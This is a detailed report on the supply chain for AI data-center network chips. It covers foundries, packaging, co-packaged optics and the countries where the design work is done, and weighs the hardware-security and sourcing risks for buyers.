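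Intel is also a limited alternative for the scale-out network. The Ethernet controllers and adapters it introduced in the second quarter of 2026 run at 10 to 200 Gb/s, according to Tan and Zinsner, while AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia offer 800 Gb/s. The E2200 comes closer, but Chips and Cheese's *Intel's E2200 "Mount Morgan" IPU at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) describes it mainly as a chip for running a cloud company's infrastructure.

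### What the cloud companies use

Google helped shape Intel's IPUs and uses the E2100. The E2200 can encrypt traffic with PSP, a protocol that Google created for its own data centers. In April 2026, Intel announced that the two companies would expand their joint development of custom IPUs, but it did not name the foundry or the process. Bloomberg's *Intel Wins Google Promise to Keep Using Xeon in Data Centers* (2026) notes that the companies disclosed no purchase commitments.

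Outside foundries make all of Intel's current IPUs, so an outside foundry is more likely to make Google's next IPU too. This guess is less certain than the one for the E2200, because Intel now advertises access to its own fabs as a reason for customers to hire its chip designers.

Google's brand names don't always show who designed the chip. Google calls its offload hardware Titanium, but the Titanium network adapter it introduced for machine learning in 2024 contained Nvidia's ConnectX-7, which TSMC made at 7 nm.

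Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs the chips on the Nitro Cards, which provide the high-speed network between AWS's GPU servers. A customer can therefore train a model on Nvidia GPUs in Amazon's cloud without sending the traffic between servers through an Nvidia NIC. TSMC probably makes the Nitro chips, since it makes Annapurna's Graviton processors and Trainium accelerators.

Microsoft announced the Azure Boost DPU, its first in-house DPU, in November 2024. It had bought the DPU start-up Fungible in 2023. TSMC makes Microsoft's own processor and AI accelerator, which suggests but does not confirm that it also makes the DPU.

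Microsoft still buys from others. AMD quotes a Microsoft manager as saying that Azure's Accelerated Connections service runs in production on an appliance built with Pensando DPUs. Azure has also long used NICs containing FPGAs, chips whose circuits the owner can configure after manufacture. A foundry making an FPGA can't know where on the chip Microsoft will put its encryption logic, so it would have trouble placing a Trojan there. But anyone who can change the configuration file can change the circuit without access to a foundry.

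Meta worked with Marvell on FBNIC, a 5 nm network controller that the companies presented in October 2024. One chip can serve up to four servers and keeps their traffic separate. Marvell had built its 5 nm chip business on TSMC's process, so TSMC probably makes FBNIC. If so, FBNIC uses the same process family as Marvell's Octeon 10 and Teralynx 10 switch, and possibly some of the same Marvell circuit blocks.

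The cloud companies' own designs reduce their dependence on Nvidia. A hidden circuit in ConnectX wouldn't be present in Nitro, and Amazon doesn't have to wait behind Nvidia's other customers for NICs. But a customer who rents a server can't inspect its adapter or choose another one, and has to rely on the cloud company to say where it was made.

### What a DPU adds to the list of suppliers

A NIC can be little more than one chip and some flash memory on a small board, but a DPU is a small server and has more parts. AMD's brief for Giglio, the Pensando DPU before Salina, lists 16 Arm processor cores, two connections to DDR5 memory, a QSPI flash chip, and a larger eMMC flash device that holds the operating system.

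When the DPU starts up, code fixed in its chip checks the digital signature on the firmware in the flash chip. That firmware then checks the operating system on the larger device before loading it into memory.

An attacker can get past these checks by stealing the vendor's signing key or exploiting a bug in the code that performs them. Thor Ultra has similar protections, including a key stored in one-time fuses on the chip, so even a plain NIC's security depends on whoever programs the fuses and signs the firmware.

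The signature checks don't protect data that the DPU writes to memory later. The encryption block in Intel's E2200, for example, supports 64 million flows, according to Chips and Cheese. An encryption key takes at least 16 bytes, so storing a separate key for each flow would take about a gigabyte, roughly thirty times the capacity of the chip's 32-megabyte cache. *Intel IPU E2200* (Fleming, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the store of encryption settings as backed by memory, which suggests that at full load most of it would sit in the LPDDR5 chips beside the DPU. Some protocols let the chip recompute keys instead of storing them, and a designer can encrypt the memory. A buyer should ask whether the DPU does either, because otherwise the buyer has to trust the memory maker with the keys too.

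Memory is also a supply problem. AMD lists 64 gigabytes of DDR5 for a Salina card, and the E2100 has 48 gigabytes of an older type. Pensando's first DPU, Capri, used HBM, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Pensando Giglio DPU for 2023 Salina DPU in 2024* (2022). Its successors use ordinary memory, so they don't compete directly with AI accelerators for HBM. But in July 2026 Tan and Zinsner described severe shortages of advanced wafers, memory and substrates, and a DPU needs all three.

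The processor cores are the least visible shared dependency, because Arm's name rarely appears on the product.

| DPU | Arm core |
|---|---|
| AMD Giglio | Cortex-A72 |
| AMD Salina | Neoverse N1 |
| Intel E2100 | Neoverse N1 |
| Intel E2200 | Neoverse N2 |
| Marvell Octeon 10 | Neoverse N2 |
| Nvidia BlueField-4 (Grace version) | Neoverse V2 |

AMD's Salina and Intel's E2100 share one core design, and Intel's E2200 and Marvell's Octeon 10 share another. A flaw can also affect several core designs at once. In March 2022 Arm disclosed Spectre-BHB, a weakness that could let one program infer data belonging to another. It affected cores including the Cortex-A72, Neoverse N1 and Neoverse N2. A cloud company that had bought DPUs from AMD, Intel and Marvell to spread its risk would have had to check all of them for the same problem.

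Arm and the operating-system developers dealt with Spectre-BHB mainly through software updates, which a DPU's owner can install without replacing the card. A hidden circuit in a widely licensed core would be much harder to fix, but someone would be more likely to notice it, since each licensee's engineers work with the design and test it.

### Confirmed and inferred foundries

As in the earlier tables, "unconfirmed" means that the evidence doesn't settle the point, not that the company has refused to say.

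| Part | Designer | Foundry | Node | Status | Evidence for the foundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Foundry confirmed** | | | | | |
| E2200 IPU | Intel | TSMC | N5 | Presented in August 2025, shipments unconfirmed | Intel says an outside foundry makes it, and ServeTheHome names TSMC |
| Octeon 10 DPU | Marvell | TSMC | 5 nm | Shipping | Marvell's 2021 announcement |
| **Foundry inferred** | | | | | |
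| E2100 IPU | Intel, with Google | TSMC, probably | Unconfirmed | In use at Google | Intel rules out its own fabs. TSMC inferred from the E2200 |
| Pollara 400 NIC | AMD | TSMC, probably | Unconfirmed | Shipping | AMD's use of TSMC for processors and GPUs |
| Vulcano NIC | AMD | TSMC, probably | Unconfirmed | Part of Helios, shipments unconfirmed | Same as Pollara |
| Salina DPU | AMD | TSMC, probably | 5 nm | Available | Same as Pollara. Node from AMD |
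| Thor 2 NIC | Broadcom | TSMC, probably | 5 nm | Shipping | TSMC's share of Broadcom's outsourced wafers |
| Thor Ultra NIC | Broadcom | TSMC, probably | 5 nm | Sampling since October 2025, volume unconfirmed | Same as Thor 2. Node from ServeTheHome |
| FBNIC | Meta and Marvell | TSMC, probably | 5 nm | Presented in October 2024 | Marvell's use of TSMC's 5 nm process |
| Nitro chips | Amazon (Annapurna Labs) | TSMC, probably | Unconfirmed | In use at AWS | Annapurna's other chips |
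| Azure Boost DPU | Microsoft | TSMC, possibly | Unconfirmed | Announced in November 2024 | Weak: Microsoft's other chips |
| **Too little evidence to infer** | | | | | |
| Next custom IPUs | Google and Intel | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | In development | Past IPUs came from outside Intel, but future ones may not |

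## How are network chips packaged, and what do built-in optics change?

A bare switch die is fragile, and its contacts are too close together to solder to a circuit board. A package spreads out the contacts, brings in power and carries away heat. An OSAT can do all the packaging for a single-die chip such as Tomahawk 5. Chips with several dies may need TSMC for part of the work. The newest switches from Nvidia and Broadcom with optics inside the package need TSMC because both companies build the optical parts with TSMC's COUPE process.

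### One die on an organic substrate

The packager forms a small copper pillar with a solder tip on each contact of the wafer, then saws the wafer into dies. A machine places each die face down on an organic substrate, a small, dense circuit board made of resin and copper, and an oven melts the solder to join them. As the two cool, the resin shrinks more than the silicon, by nearly a tenth of a millimeter across the largest dies. The packager fills the gap under the die with epoxy so that the joints don't crack, adds a lid or a stiffening ring, attaches solder balls to the underside of the substrate and tests the part.

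ASE, SPIL and Amkor can each do all of these steps. Broadcom names all three among its packagers in its annual report, but doesn't say there which of them packages Tomahawk 5. The substrate comes from other companies, such as Ibiden in Japan and Unimicron in Taiwan. More complex packages also need substrates, usually larger ones, so a substrate shortage can delay any switch chip.

### Several dies, with or without CoWoS

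Packagers, including OSATs, can also mount several dies side by side on one organic substrate. But the substrate's wiring is fairly coarse, which limits how much data can pass between dies. An interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring, can sit between the dies and the substrate to carry more data.

TSMC's version is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". TSMC places the dies on a wafer of interposers, fills the gaps with molding compound, grinds the wafer thin and cuts it into modules. TSMC or a contractor then mounts each module on an organic substrate. The original type, CoWoS-S, has a silicon interposer, while CoWoS-R has an organic one, which tolerates warping better, according to *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026).

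OSATs sell their own alternatives to CoWoS, called fan-out packages. The packager embeds the dies in molding compound and builds thin wiring layers across them to spread the contacts beyond the edges of the silicon. A multi-die switch therefore needs TSMC's packaging lines only if its vendor designed it for CoWoS.

A switch's bandwidth of 102.4 Tb/s doesn't show whether its vendor connected the chiplets through an organic substrate or an interposer. Patel and colleagues give about 1.8 Tb/s per millimeter of die edge for a standard connection through an organic substrate and about 10 Tb/s through an interposer. At those rates, a 102.4 Tb/s core die would need 57 millimeters of edge with the substrate and 10 with the interposer, or double that if the figures count both directions. A die at the reticle limit has a perimeter of 118 millimeters, so even the 114 millimeters that the substrate might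 require could just fit.

Broadcom hasn't disclosed whether the ordinary Tomahawk 6, which uses pluggable optics, uses CoWoS packaging. ServeTheHome photographed both versions of the chip in 2025. The chiplets are clearly visible, but a photograph from above can't show whether an interposer sits under the dies. The version with 1,024 lanes has a much larger package because it needs more contacts.

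The evidence for Spectrum-6 is better. Patel and colleagues describe the version with built-in optics as a CoWoS assembly. They say Nvidia and Broadcom have kept conventional SerDes partly to avoid designing separate chips for copper and optics. The version for pluggable optics therefore probably contains the same interposer module, though Nvidia hasn't confirmed this.

### Why put optics in the package?

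In a conventional switch, electrical signals travel 15 to 30 centimeters from the chip to a pluggable transceiver, a removable module at the front panel that turns them into light. NVIDIA says the signal can lose 22 decibels on the way, which leaves less than 1 per cent of its power. The module therefore needs a digital signal processor (DSP) to clean the signal up.

Co-packaged optics (CPO) replace the module with an optical engine, a small part beside the switch chip that converts between electricity and light. The loss falls to about 4 decibels, so roughly 40 per cent of the signal's power arrives and the DSP is no longer needed. Nvidia says this cuts the power used per connection from about 30 watts to 9, and has since claimed a fivefold reduction for its Ethernet version.

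Meta's measurements are more useful because Meta buys switches rather than selling them. Patel and colleagues report that Meta found Bailly, Broadcom's optical version of Tomahawk 5, used 5.4 watts per 800 Gb/s, including the lasers, while a pluggable module used about 15 watts. That saving is large, but smaller than the one Nvidia claims for its own switches.

### How COUPE joins electronics and light

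An optical engine has a photonic chip, which carries the light, and an electronic chip, which controls it. To send data, Nvidia's engine passes steady light from an external laser by a ring about a hundredth of a millimeter across. A voltage from the electronic chip changes which wavelength the ring absorbs, and so how much of the laser's light gets through. Each of four brightness levels encodes two bits. When data arrives, a detector turns the incoming light into a weak current, which the electronic chip amplifies.

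These rings are very sensitive to temperature and to small manufacturing errors. NVIDIA says its work with TSMC solved both problems at production scale, so moving the design to another foundry would take more than copying the layout.

In COUPE (Compact Universal Photonic Engine), TSMC stacks an electronic chip on a photonic chip made on a different process. Instead of using solder bumps, it polishes both surfaces flat, presses them together and heats them until the copper contacts fuse. TSMC says the shorter signal path lets the connection carry more than 23 times as much data per unit of area as one with bumps at the same power.

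TSMC also bonds a piece of silicon with a tiny lens onto the stack. Light from a fiber comes down through the lens and hits a grating, a pattern of fine ridges that turns it sideways into the photonic chip. A metal mirror underneath reflects light that would otherwise escape. According to a TSMC conference paper cited in ytyuted's *EP36. 解析 NVIDIA 次世代光學引擎*, this design loses about 0.3 decibels, or 7 per cent of the light. Gratings without the lens and mirror usually lose more than 1.5 decibels, or about 30 per cent. In a later paper summarized by SEMI VISION, TSMC found that the finished stack lost about as much light as the photonic wafer alone and passed several reliability tests.

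Sources disagree about the process nodes used for the electronic and photonic chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia outlines plans for using light for communication between AI GPUs* and Silicon Semiconductor's *Exploring packaging technologies* both say the electronic chip is the 65 nm part. Patel and colleagues say the photonic chip is. They give N7 for the electronic chip when describing COUPE in general and N6 when describing Nvidia's engine.

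Neither Nvidia's technical articles nor its Hot Chips presentation, *Co-Packaged Silicon Photonics Switches for Gigawatt AI Factories* (Shainer, 2025), gives the process nodes. But the physics supports Patel and colleagues, because light-carrying structures gain nothing from a smaller process, while drivers and amplifiers running at 200 Gb/s per lane gain a lot. N6 is a refinement of N7, so their two figures describe the same process family. The best entry for Nvidia's engine is a 65 nm photonic chip and a 6 nm electronic chip, with a note that Nvidia hasn't confirmed either in these publications.

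### Which steps need TSMC?

| Step | Packages that need it | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Mount dies on an organic substrate | One die, and some with several | OSAT or TSMC |
| Join dies on an interposer | Some with several dies | TSMC for CoWoS. OSATs have alternatives |
| Mount the interposer module on a substrate | Same as above | OSAT or TSMC |
| Fabricate the photonic chip | Built-in optics | TSMC for COUPE. Other foundries for other designs |
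| Bond the photonic and electronic chips | Built-in optics | TSMC for COUPE. An OSAT for fan-out engines |
| Mount the engines and attach fibers | Built-in optics | OSAT or another specialist |
| Final test | All | OSAT or TSMC |

Nvidia has named its manufacturers for Spectrum-X Photonics, the optical version of its Ethernet switch. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production With 4x Fewer Lasers* lists TSMC for photonic fabrication, SPIL for packaging and testing, Lumentum for laser chips, TFC Communication for laser modules and Foxconn for final assembly.

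SPIL's role is consistent with the report that the switch uses CoWoS if TSMC joins the dies on the interposer and bonds the engines' chips, and SPIL then mounts everything on the substrate. This is the most likely division of work, but Nvidia's list isn't detailed enough to confirm it, so a buyer would need to ask which company does each step.

### Nvidia's two optical switches

Quantum-X Photonics is the InfiniBand version. Six removable subassemblies surround each switch chip, and each holds three optical engines, for a total of 18. Each engine handles 1.6 Tb/s over eight lanes, which adds up to the chip's 28.8 Tb/s. An engine uses eight fibers to send, eight to receive and two to bring in laser light, so the full switch, with four chips, has 1,296 fibers running to its engines.

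The subassemblies plug into sockets, so the assembler can test each one first and replace a bad one without scrapping the switch chip. Patel and colleagues note that purists would call this near-packaged optics because the engines are removable. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Weaves Silicon Photonics Into InfiniBand And Ethernet* judged that Nvidia designed the small modules for low cost and high yield.

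Nvidia also says that the subassemblies sit on the package's "interposer". This isn't good evidence that Quantum-X needs TSMC's CoWoS lines, because the switch chip is a single die and engineers also use the word for intermediate layers other than the one in CoWoS.

Spectrum-X Photonics has 32 working optical engines around each switch chip, and each engine carries 3.2 Tb/s. Nvidia solders the engines to the substrate. Patel and colleagues count 36 engines, including four spares. Nvidia lists 32 and doesn't mention spares, but it may be counting only the engines in use.

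Spare engines could raise yield considerably. Suppose each soldered engine has a 1 per cent chance of being bad. With 32 engines and no spares, about 72 per cent of packages would have no bad engines. If each of the package's four sides has nine engines and needs only eight, almost 99 per cent of packages would pass. The failure rate and the arrangement of the spares are assumptions, but the example shows why Nvidia might pay for four spare engines.

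The substrate for Spectrum-X Photonics measures 110 by 110 millimeters, more than twice the area of the package for Nvidia's Blackwell GPU. It carries 81 pieces of silicon, counting the switch's nine dies and two chips in each of 36 optical engines. The packager has to confirm that every piece is genuine and works. Removable engines have a different weakness, because someone who can open the switch could swap one after it leaves the factory.

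Both switches keep their lasers in replaceable modules on the outside, away from the heat of the switch chip. Quantum-X needs 18 modules with eight lasers each, or 144 lasers. The same switch with pluggable transceivers would need 576, based on the eight lasers per 1.6 Tb/s given in Shainer's slides. Fewer lasers should mean fewer failures, but each one now feeds four lanes. An operator can replace a laser module without opening the switch, but replacing a broken fiber connector means working inside it among hundreds of other fibers.

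### Broadcom's Bailly and Davisson

Broadcom shipped switches with built-in optics before Nvidia did. Its first, Humboldt, used optics for half of Tomahawk 4's bandwidth and electrical connections for the rest. Its second, Bailly, puts all of Tomahawk 5's 51.2 Tb/s through eight optical engines, each with 64 lanes of 100 Gb/s. TSMC makes the engines' chips on its N7 process, according to *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026).

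SPIL assembles Bailly's engines in a fan-out package. The electronic chip sits in molding compound, with copper pillars connecting it to the substrate below. Through-mold vias, which are copper columns through the compound, carry signals to the photonic chip above. OSATs already used fan-out packaging for phone chips, so Broadcom could use an established method and didn't need TSMC to join the two chips.

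The columns become a problem at higher speeds because each one stores a little electrical charge, which has to build up or drain away whenever the signal changes. A 100 Gb/s lane carrying two bits per symbol has about 19 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) for each change. At 200 Gb/s it has only about 9, and the signal levels start to blur together. Patel and colleagues understand that SPIL's method can't go beyond 100 Gb/s per lane for this reason. TSMC's direct bond avoids the columns, which explains Broadcom's move to COUPE better than a general preference for TSMC would.

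Broadcom (2025) announced that the engines in Davisson, the optical version of Tomahawk 6, use COUPE technology, and ServeTheHome's *Broadcom Tomahawk 6* reports the same. Davisson has sixteen engines of 6.4 Tb/s each, with 200 Gb/s lanes. Some later reports still place the move to COUPE in the future. For example, Ahmad and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that Broadcom "will be switching to COUPE".

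Broadcom describes the rest of Davisson's package as "advanced substrate-level multi-chip packaging", so the engines are probably on the substrate, but it's unclear whether the switch dies have an interposer beneath them. Broadcom doesn't name the packager. In the announcement, TSMC's North American president says TSMC supported Davisson with its "advanced semiconductor manufacturing expertise" as well as COUPE, which is slight further evidence that TSMC makes the Tomahawk 6 dies.

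| | Quantum-X Photonics | Spectrum-X Photonics | Bailly | Davisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor and protocol | Nvidia, InfiniBand | Nvidia, Ethernet | Broadcom, Ethernet | Broadcom, Ethernet |
| Bandwidth per switch chip | 28.8 Tb/s | 102.4 Tb/s | 51.2 Tb/s | 102.4 Tb/s |
| Working engines per chip | 18 | 32, plus 4 spares according to Patel and colleagues | 8 | 16 |
| Speed per lane | 200 Gb/s | 200 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s | 200 Gb/s |
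| How the engine's chips are joined | COUPE | COUPE | Fan-out package | COUPE |
| Engine attachment | Socketed subassemblies | Soldered to the substrate | On the switch package | On the switch package |
| Named packager | Unconfirmed | SPIL | SPIL, for the engines | Unconfirmed |

SPIL worked on both Bailly and Spectrum-X Photonics, so a buyer with one switch from each vendor could still depend on the same packaging company. The two products may use different SPIL plants, but neither vendor has published the locations.

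### What moves to TSMC

Patel and colleagues report that GlobalFoundries and Tower were the preferred foundries for photonic chips until recently, and that TSMC had only a small share. A transceiver maker could buy photonic chips from either foundry, a DSP from another company and assembly from a third. TSMC doesn't package photonic wafers from other foundries, so a company that chooses COUPE effectively has to buy its photonic chips from TSMC too. The source for this restriction is analysts rather than a published TSMC policy, and TSMC could change it.

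Ayar Labs, which designs optical engines for other companies' chips, shows how quickly this can happen. GlobalFoundries made the first two generations of its engines, with the optics and electronics on a single 45 nm chip. That is simpler than stacking two chips, but processes that combine the two don't go below about 35 nm, which limits the speed of the electronics. Ayar Labs chose TSMC's COUPE for its third generation, which it has shown with the chip-design company Alchip, as Tom's Hardware's *Industry's first TSMC COUPE-based optical connectivity solution for next-gen AI chips displayed* reports.

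A fault in TSMC's bonding process could now delay Quantum-X, Spectrum-X and Davisson at the same time, even though they come from two vendors and use two protocols. With pluggable optics, a bad batch of modules from one supplier wouldn't affect the switch chips, and the operator could fit another supplier's modules.

Buyers also lose some bargaining power, because they can get competing quotes for transceivers but have to take the built-in optical engines that come with the switch. Patel and colleagues estimate that transceivers for a 144-port Quantum switch cost about $72,000, while the built-in engines and lasers cost Nvidia $35,000 to $40,000. If Nvidia adds its usual margin, which they put at 60 per cent, the buyer pays $80,000 to $90,000 for the built-in optics.

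### What stays outside TSMC

Pluggable modules are still the standard choice, and Nvidia and Broadcom both sell versions of their 102.4 Tb/s chips that use them. Industry standards cover a module's electrical signals, optical signals and physical shape, so modules from different companies are interchangeable. Broadcom says Davisson works with standard 200 Gb/s-per-lane transceivers at the other end of a link. An operator can therefore use built-in optics in some switches and pluggable modules in others.

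Most buyers have little reason to adopt built-in optics quickly. Patel and colleagues calculate that the optics would cut the power used by a three-layer network by 23 per cent, but would cut the whole cluster's power by only 2 per cent and its total cost by 3 per cent. The saving in power is small because the GPUs use far more than the network does. If the larger switches let the operator remove a layer, the savings rise to 4 per cent of the cluster's power and 7 per cent of its cost. Patel and colleagues also report that Google, Broadcom's largest customer for custom chips, is especially reluctant to adopt built-in optics because it doubts their reliability.

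TSMC is still in the supply chain for pluggable modules. Marvell and Broadcom supply most of the DSPs in fast modules, and TSMC probably makes those DSPs. COUPE can also go inside a pluggable module. TweakTown's *TSMC's next-gen COUPE tech* quotes TSMC's 2024 plan to qualify it for pluggables in 2025, before adding it to CoWoS packages in 2026. A buyer who wants modules that don't depend on COUPE has to ask the module maker which company fabricated the photonic chip.

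The lasers come from other companies. Silicon emits light very poorly, so laser makers use indium phosphide, which is processed in separate factories on smaller wafers. NAND Research's *NVIDIA Optics Supply Chain* names Coherent and Lumentum as Nvidia's two main suppliers of lasers and optical components, and Nvidia's launch announcement, NVIDIA (2025), lists both as partners. StorageReview's production list includes only Lumentum for the laser chips, so Coherent may not yet be making them for Spectrum-X in volume.

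Built-in optics need fewer lasers, but each must be powerful because some light is lost at every connector on its path. Patel and colleagues put the requirement at 24.5 dBm, or about 280 milliwatts. Lasers at that power run hotter and wear out sooner. A laser shortage would affect these switches even if TSMC had enough capacity.

At least one company, Japan's NTT, is trying to avoid COUPE while keeping Broadcom's switch chips. Patel and colleagues report that NTT is buying bare Tomahawk 6 dies and adding its own optical engines. NTT has spent decades on photonics research, so few other buyers could do the same.

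### How many optical switches can the industry make?

Patel and colleagues expected vendors to ship 10,000 to 15,000 switches with built-in optics in 2026. The forecast counts all models equally, so the amount of networking it represents depends heavily on which models ship. Ten thousand of Nvidia's largest optical switch, the SN6800, would be enough for 13 two-layer networks, each using 768 switches to provide 131,072 ports of 800 Gb/s. The smaller SN6810 has a quarter of the SN6800's bandwidth.

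The number of engines per switch varies just as widely. An SN6810 has 36, including spares, a Quantum-X switch has 72 and an SN6800 has 144. The forecast could therefore require from 360,000 to about 2.2 million engines. TSMC doesn't appear to have published how many it can make.

By late July 2026, Nvidia had begun shipping its Spectrum-X Photonics switch to select partners, while Broadcom was still making limited shipments of Bailly, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA and Broadcom Begin Volume Ramp of CPO Switches* (2026). Nvidia announced full production of the switch soon afterward. Broadcom had been sampling Davisson with early customers since October 2025, although it described Davisson as "now shipping" in the first sentence of its announcement.

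TrendForce expects optical engine yields, photonic wafer supply and advanced packaging capacity to limit growth. Photonic lines take a long time to build, so suppliers can't add much capacity in the near term. COUPE also competes with AI accelerators for packaging resources, so TSMC may have to choose between packaging more accelerators and packaging more of the switches that connect them.

TrendForce expects volumes to rise substantially in 2027 and 2028. Until then, a buyer who orders switches with built-in optics could ask the vendor for the right to take the pluggable version of the same chip if the optical one is late. The pluggable version uses more power and needs transceivers, but its delivery doesn't depend on the supply of optical engines.

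## In which countries are the chips designed?

Nvidia and Cisco design much of their network silicon in Israel, and Marvell probably designed its newest switch chip there too. Broadcom's Jericho line and Amazon's Nitro chips come from teams that started in Israel. Broadcom's Tomahawk and AMD's Pensando chips come from teams that started in California.

All six companies have their headquarters in the United States, but headquarters are a poor guide to where the engineers work, because most of these companies bought their network-chip teams and the engineers often stayed where they were.

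### Nvidia and Mellanox

Nvidia acquired its InfiniBand and Ethernet business by buying Mellanox, an Israeli company. It announced the $6.9 billion deal in March 2019 after outbidding Intel (Dobush, 2019, *Nvidia Outbids Intel to Acquire Israeli Chipmaker Mellanox for $6.9 Billion*) and completed it in 2020.

Most of the work has stayed in Israel. Nvidia largely develops and manages its networking products in Yokneam, a town near Haifa, according to Globes' *Nvidia’s advantage is in connectivity born in Israel*. In January 2026 it was still advertising there for engineers to design and verify networking chips (Nvidia, *Chip Design Engineer*, 2026). Nvidia has seven research centers in the country, with more than 5,000 employees, according to The Times of Israel's *Jensen Huang’s dramatic exit clouds Nvidia's plans to expand its Israel footprint*. In its *2026 Annual Report*, Nvidia reports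 about 6,000 employees in "the region" and says they mostly support its networking products, though some work in operations and sales.

The four Rubin chips that Huang credited to Israeli engineers are probably the NVLink 6 Switch, ConnectX-9, BlueField-4 and Spectrum-6. United with Israel, an advocacy site, lists those four and the Vera processor. Huang's own count is better evidence than the site's list, but Israeli engineers may have worked on part of Vera.

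The Quantum switches aren't among these chips, but InfiniBand was Mellanox's original business, so Quantum is the family whose design is least likely to have moved to another country. A buyer who changes from Nvidia's InfiniBand to its Ethernet therefore stays with the same design organization in the same country.

### Cisco, Broadcom and two start-ups

Cisco's Silicon One came from Leaba Semiconductor, a start-up that Cisco bought in 2016. *A Silicon Chip Developed in Israel Powers Cisco’s New Router Series* (Kabir, 2019) reported that Cisco developed the first Silicon One chips at its center in Caesarea, Israel.

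Cisco's job advertisements are the best public evidence of what the Caesarea engineers do now, and they suggest that the site handles both early and late stages of chip design. *Senior Asic Design* describes a team that works on chips from definition to validation. *Physical Design Team Leader* is for a job turning the circuit description into the layout file that goes to the foundry. *IC Package Engineer* is for a job on a team that designs the package.

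A job advertisement can't show which chip a new employee would work on, and Cisco seems to reuse old text in its advertisements. For example, Cisco's *HW Board Design Engineer* (2026), posted in March, still mentions building a new internet "for the 5G era". Cisco's *ASIC Architect* refers to a "multi-geography silicon organization", so engineers elsewhere contribute too. But Cisco describes the former Leaba team as central to its chip design group, so the team in Caesarea probably contributed substantially to the G200 and G300.

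Broadcom's Jericho line came from Dune Networks, which Broadcom bought in December 2009. Globes' *Broadcom buys Israeli start-up Dune Networks* (2009) describes a company of 100 people with offices in Yakum, north of Tel Aviv, and Sunnyvale, California. socalTECH's *Broadcom Completes Dune Networks Buy* (2009) says Dune was based in Sunnyvale, with "additional operations in Israel". Both descriptions could be accurate if Dune had its engineers in one country and its customers in the other.

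There is much less evidence about where Broadcom designs Jericho today. The Israeli team probably still does a large part of the work, because each generation builds on the last, but Broadcom doesn't appear to have said so for Jericho 4.

Dune's chief executive, Eyal Dagan, later co-founded Leaba, so the teams behind the rival Jericho and Silicon One chips were both once led by him. Leaba started its own design years after Broadcom bought Dune, so the two families don't necessarily share circuits. But engineers take their habits and preferred solutions with them, so the chips could have similar weaknesses even if they share no code.

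### Did Teralynx move to Israel?

Marvell's Teralynx line began in California. Innovium, the start-up that created it, was in San Jose and had about 230 employees when Marvell agreed to buy it for $1.1 billion in stock, according to Converge Digest. Marvell (2021) announced the completion of the deal on October 5, 2021.

The Next Platform's *Setting The Stage For 1.6T Ethernet, And Driving 800G Now* reports that engineers from Marvell and two companies it had bought, Innovium and Inphi, jointly designed the SerDes for Teralynx 10.

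Globes' *Marvell unveils optical communications chip developed in Israel* (2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of the engineers behind a new Marvell data-center chip work in Petah Tikva and Yokneam, Israel. The article doesn't name the chip and calls it a processor for optical communication, which sounds more like a part for transceivers than a switch.

Even so, the chip is probably the T100. Globes published the article on June 4, 2026, three days after Marvell (2026) announced the T100, and describes the new chip as a direct competitor to Nvidia's Mellanox-based products. It also traces the division responsible to Galileo, an Israeli maker of Ethernet switch chips that Marvell bought in 2000. Marvell's transceiver chips, by contrast, come from its Inphi side. Marvell's job advertisement *Staff Electrical Validation Engineer* shows that the company also tests high-speed switch chips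 in Yokneam.

If the chip is the T100, the current Teralynx product was designed in Israel, even though the Teralynx line came from San Jose. Marvell's headcount is also a poor guide to where the chip was designed, because Globes gives the company 500 employees in Israel, less than 7 per cent of the 7,480 people it employed worldwide in January 2026.

Galileo also links Marvell to two competitors. Galileo's chief executive was Avigdor Willenz, and his deputy, Eyal Waldman, later founded Mellanox. Willenz later co-founded Annapurna Labs, which Amazon bought in 2015 and which designs the Nitro chips. Annapurna now has engineers in the United States as well as Israel, and it isn't clear how Amazon divides the Nitro work between the two countries.

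### The Californian teams

Tomahawk comes from Broadcom's own switch group in San Jose, not from Dune. Broadcom has engineers in many countries, so Israeli engineers could have worked on some part of a Tomahawk chip, but there is no good evidence that they had a large role.

Pensando is also based in California. Former Cisco executives and engineers founded it in 2017, and AMD finished buying it in May 2022. AMD doesn't appear to have published how it divides the work on Pollara, Vulcano and Salina among its sites.

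| Chip family | Where the team began | Present owner since | Where design work happens now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Quantum, Spectrum, ConnectX and BlueField | Mellanox, Israel | 2020 | Mainly Israel |
| Cisco Silicon One | Leaba, Israel | 2016 | Israel and other sites |
| Broadcom Jericho | Dune, Israel and California | 2009 | Unconfirmed, probably Israel in large part |
| Amazon Nitro | Annapurna, Israel | 2015 | Israel and the United States, division unconfirmed |
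| Marvell Teralynx | Innovium, California | 2021 | Probably mainly Israel for the T100 |
| Broadcom Tomahawk | Broadcom, California | In-house | Probably mainly California |
| AMD Pensando | Pensando, California | 2022 | Unconfirmed, probably California in large part |

### India and Vietnam

A large chip takes several hundred engineers to design, and their employer may spread the work over three or four countries. Engineers at one site might write the circuit description, while those at a second simulate it to find mistakes and those at a third arrange the layout.

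Marvell discloses more about where it designs its chips than most of its competitors do. India is its second-largest research organization, with teams in Bangalore, Pune and Hyderabad, and the company plans to double its headcount there within three years (Marvell, 2026). The Indian teams work on analog circuits, subsystems, firmware and what Marvell calls "end-to-end silicon development", so they do more than finish designs that others have started. Vietnam is Marvell's third-largest research hub, with more than 500 engineers, according to GlobalData's company profile *Marvell Technology Inc*.

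Marvell doesn't say which of these teams worked on Teralynx. Even if four-fifths of the T100's engineers were in Israel, the rest could have been in India, Vietnam or California, and a small team can be responsible for an important block. A buyer who wants to know who could have changed a chip has to ask which sites had write access to the design files.

All these teams also rely on a few suppliers for design software, chiefly Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, and for licensed circuit blocks. In 2021, Marvell signed a ten-year license for one vendor's entire portfolio, according to a note in its accounts on edgar.tools.

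### What a shared country means

Nvidia and Cisco both design chips in Israel, Nvidia in Yokneam and Cisco in Caesarea, but they have separate employees, code repositories and reviewers. Engineers at one company can't open the other's code, so someone who wanted to alter both companies' chips would have to get past two sets of controls. For a buyer worried about a dishonest employee, the two companies are therefore separate points of trust.

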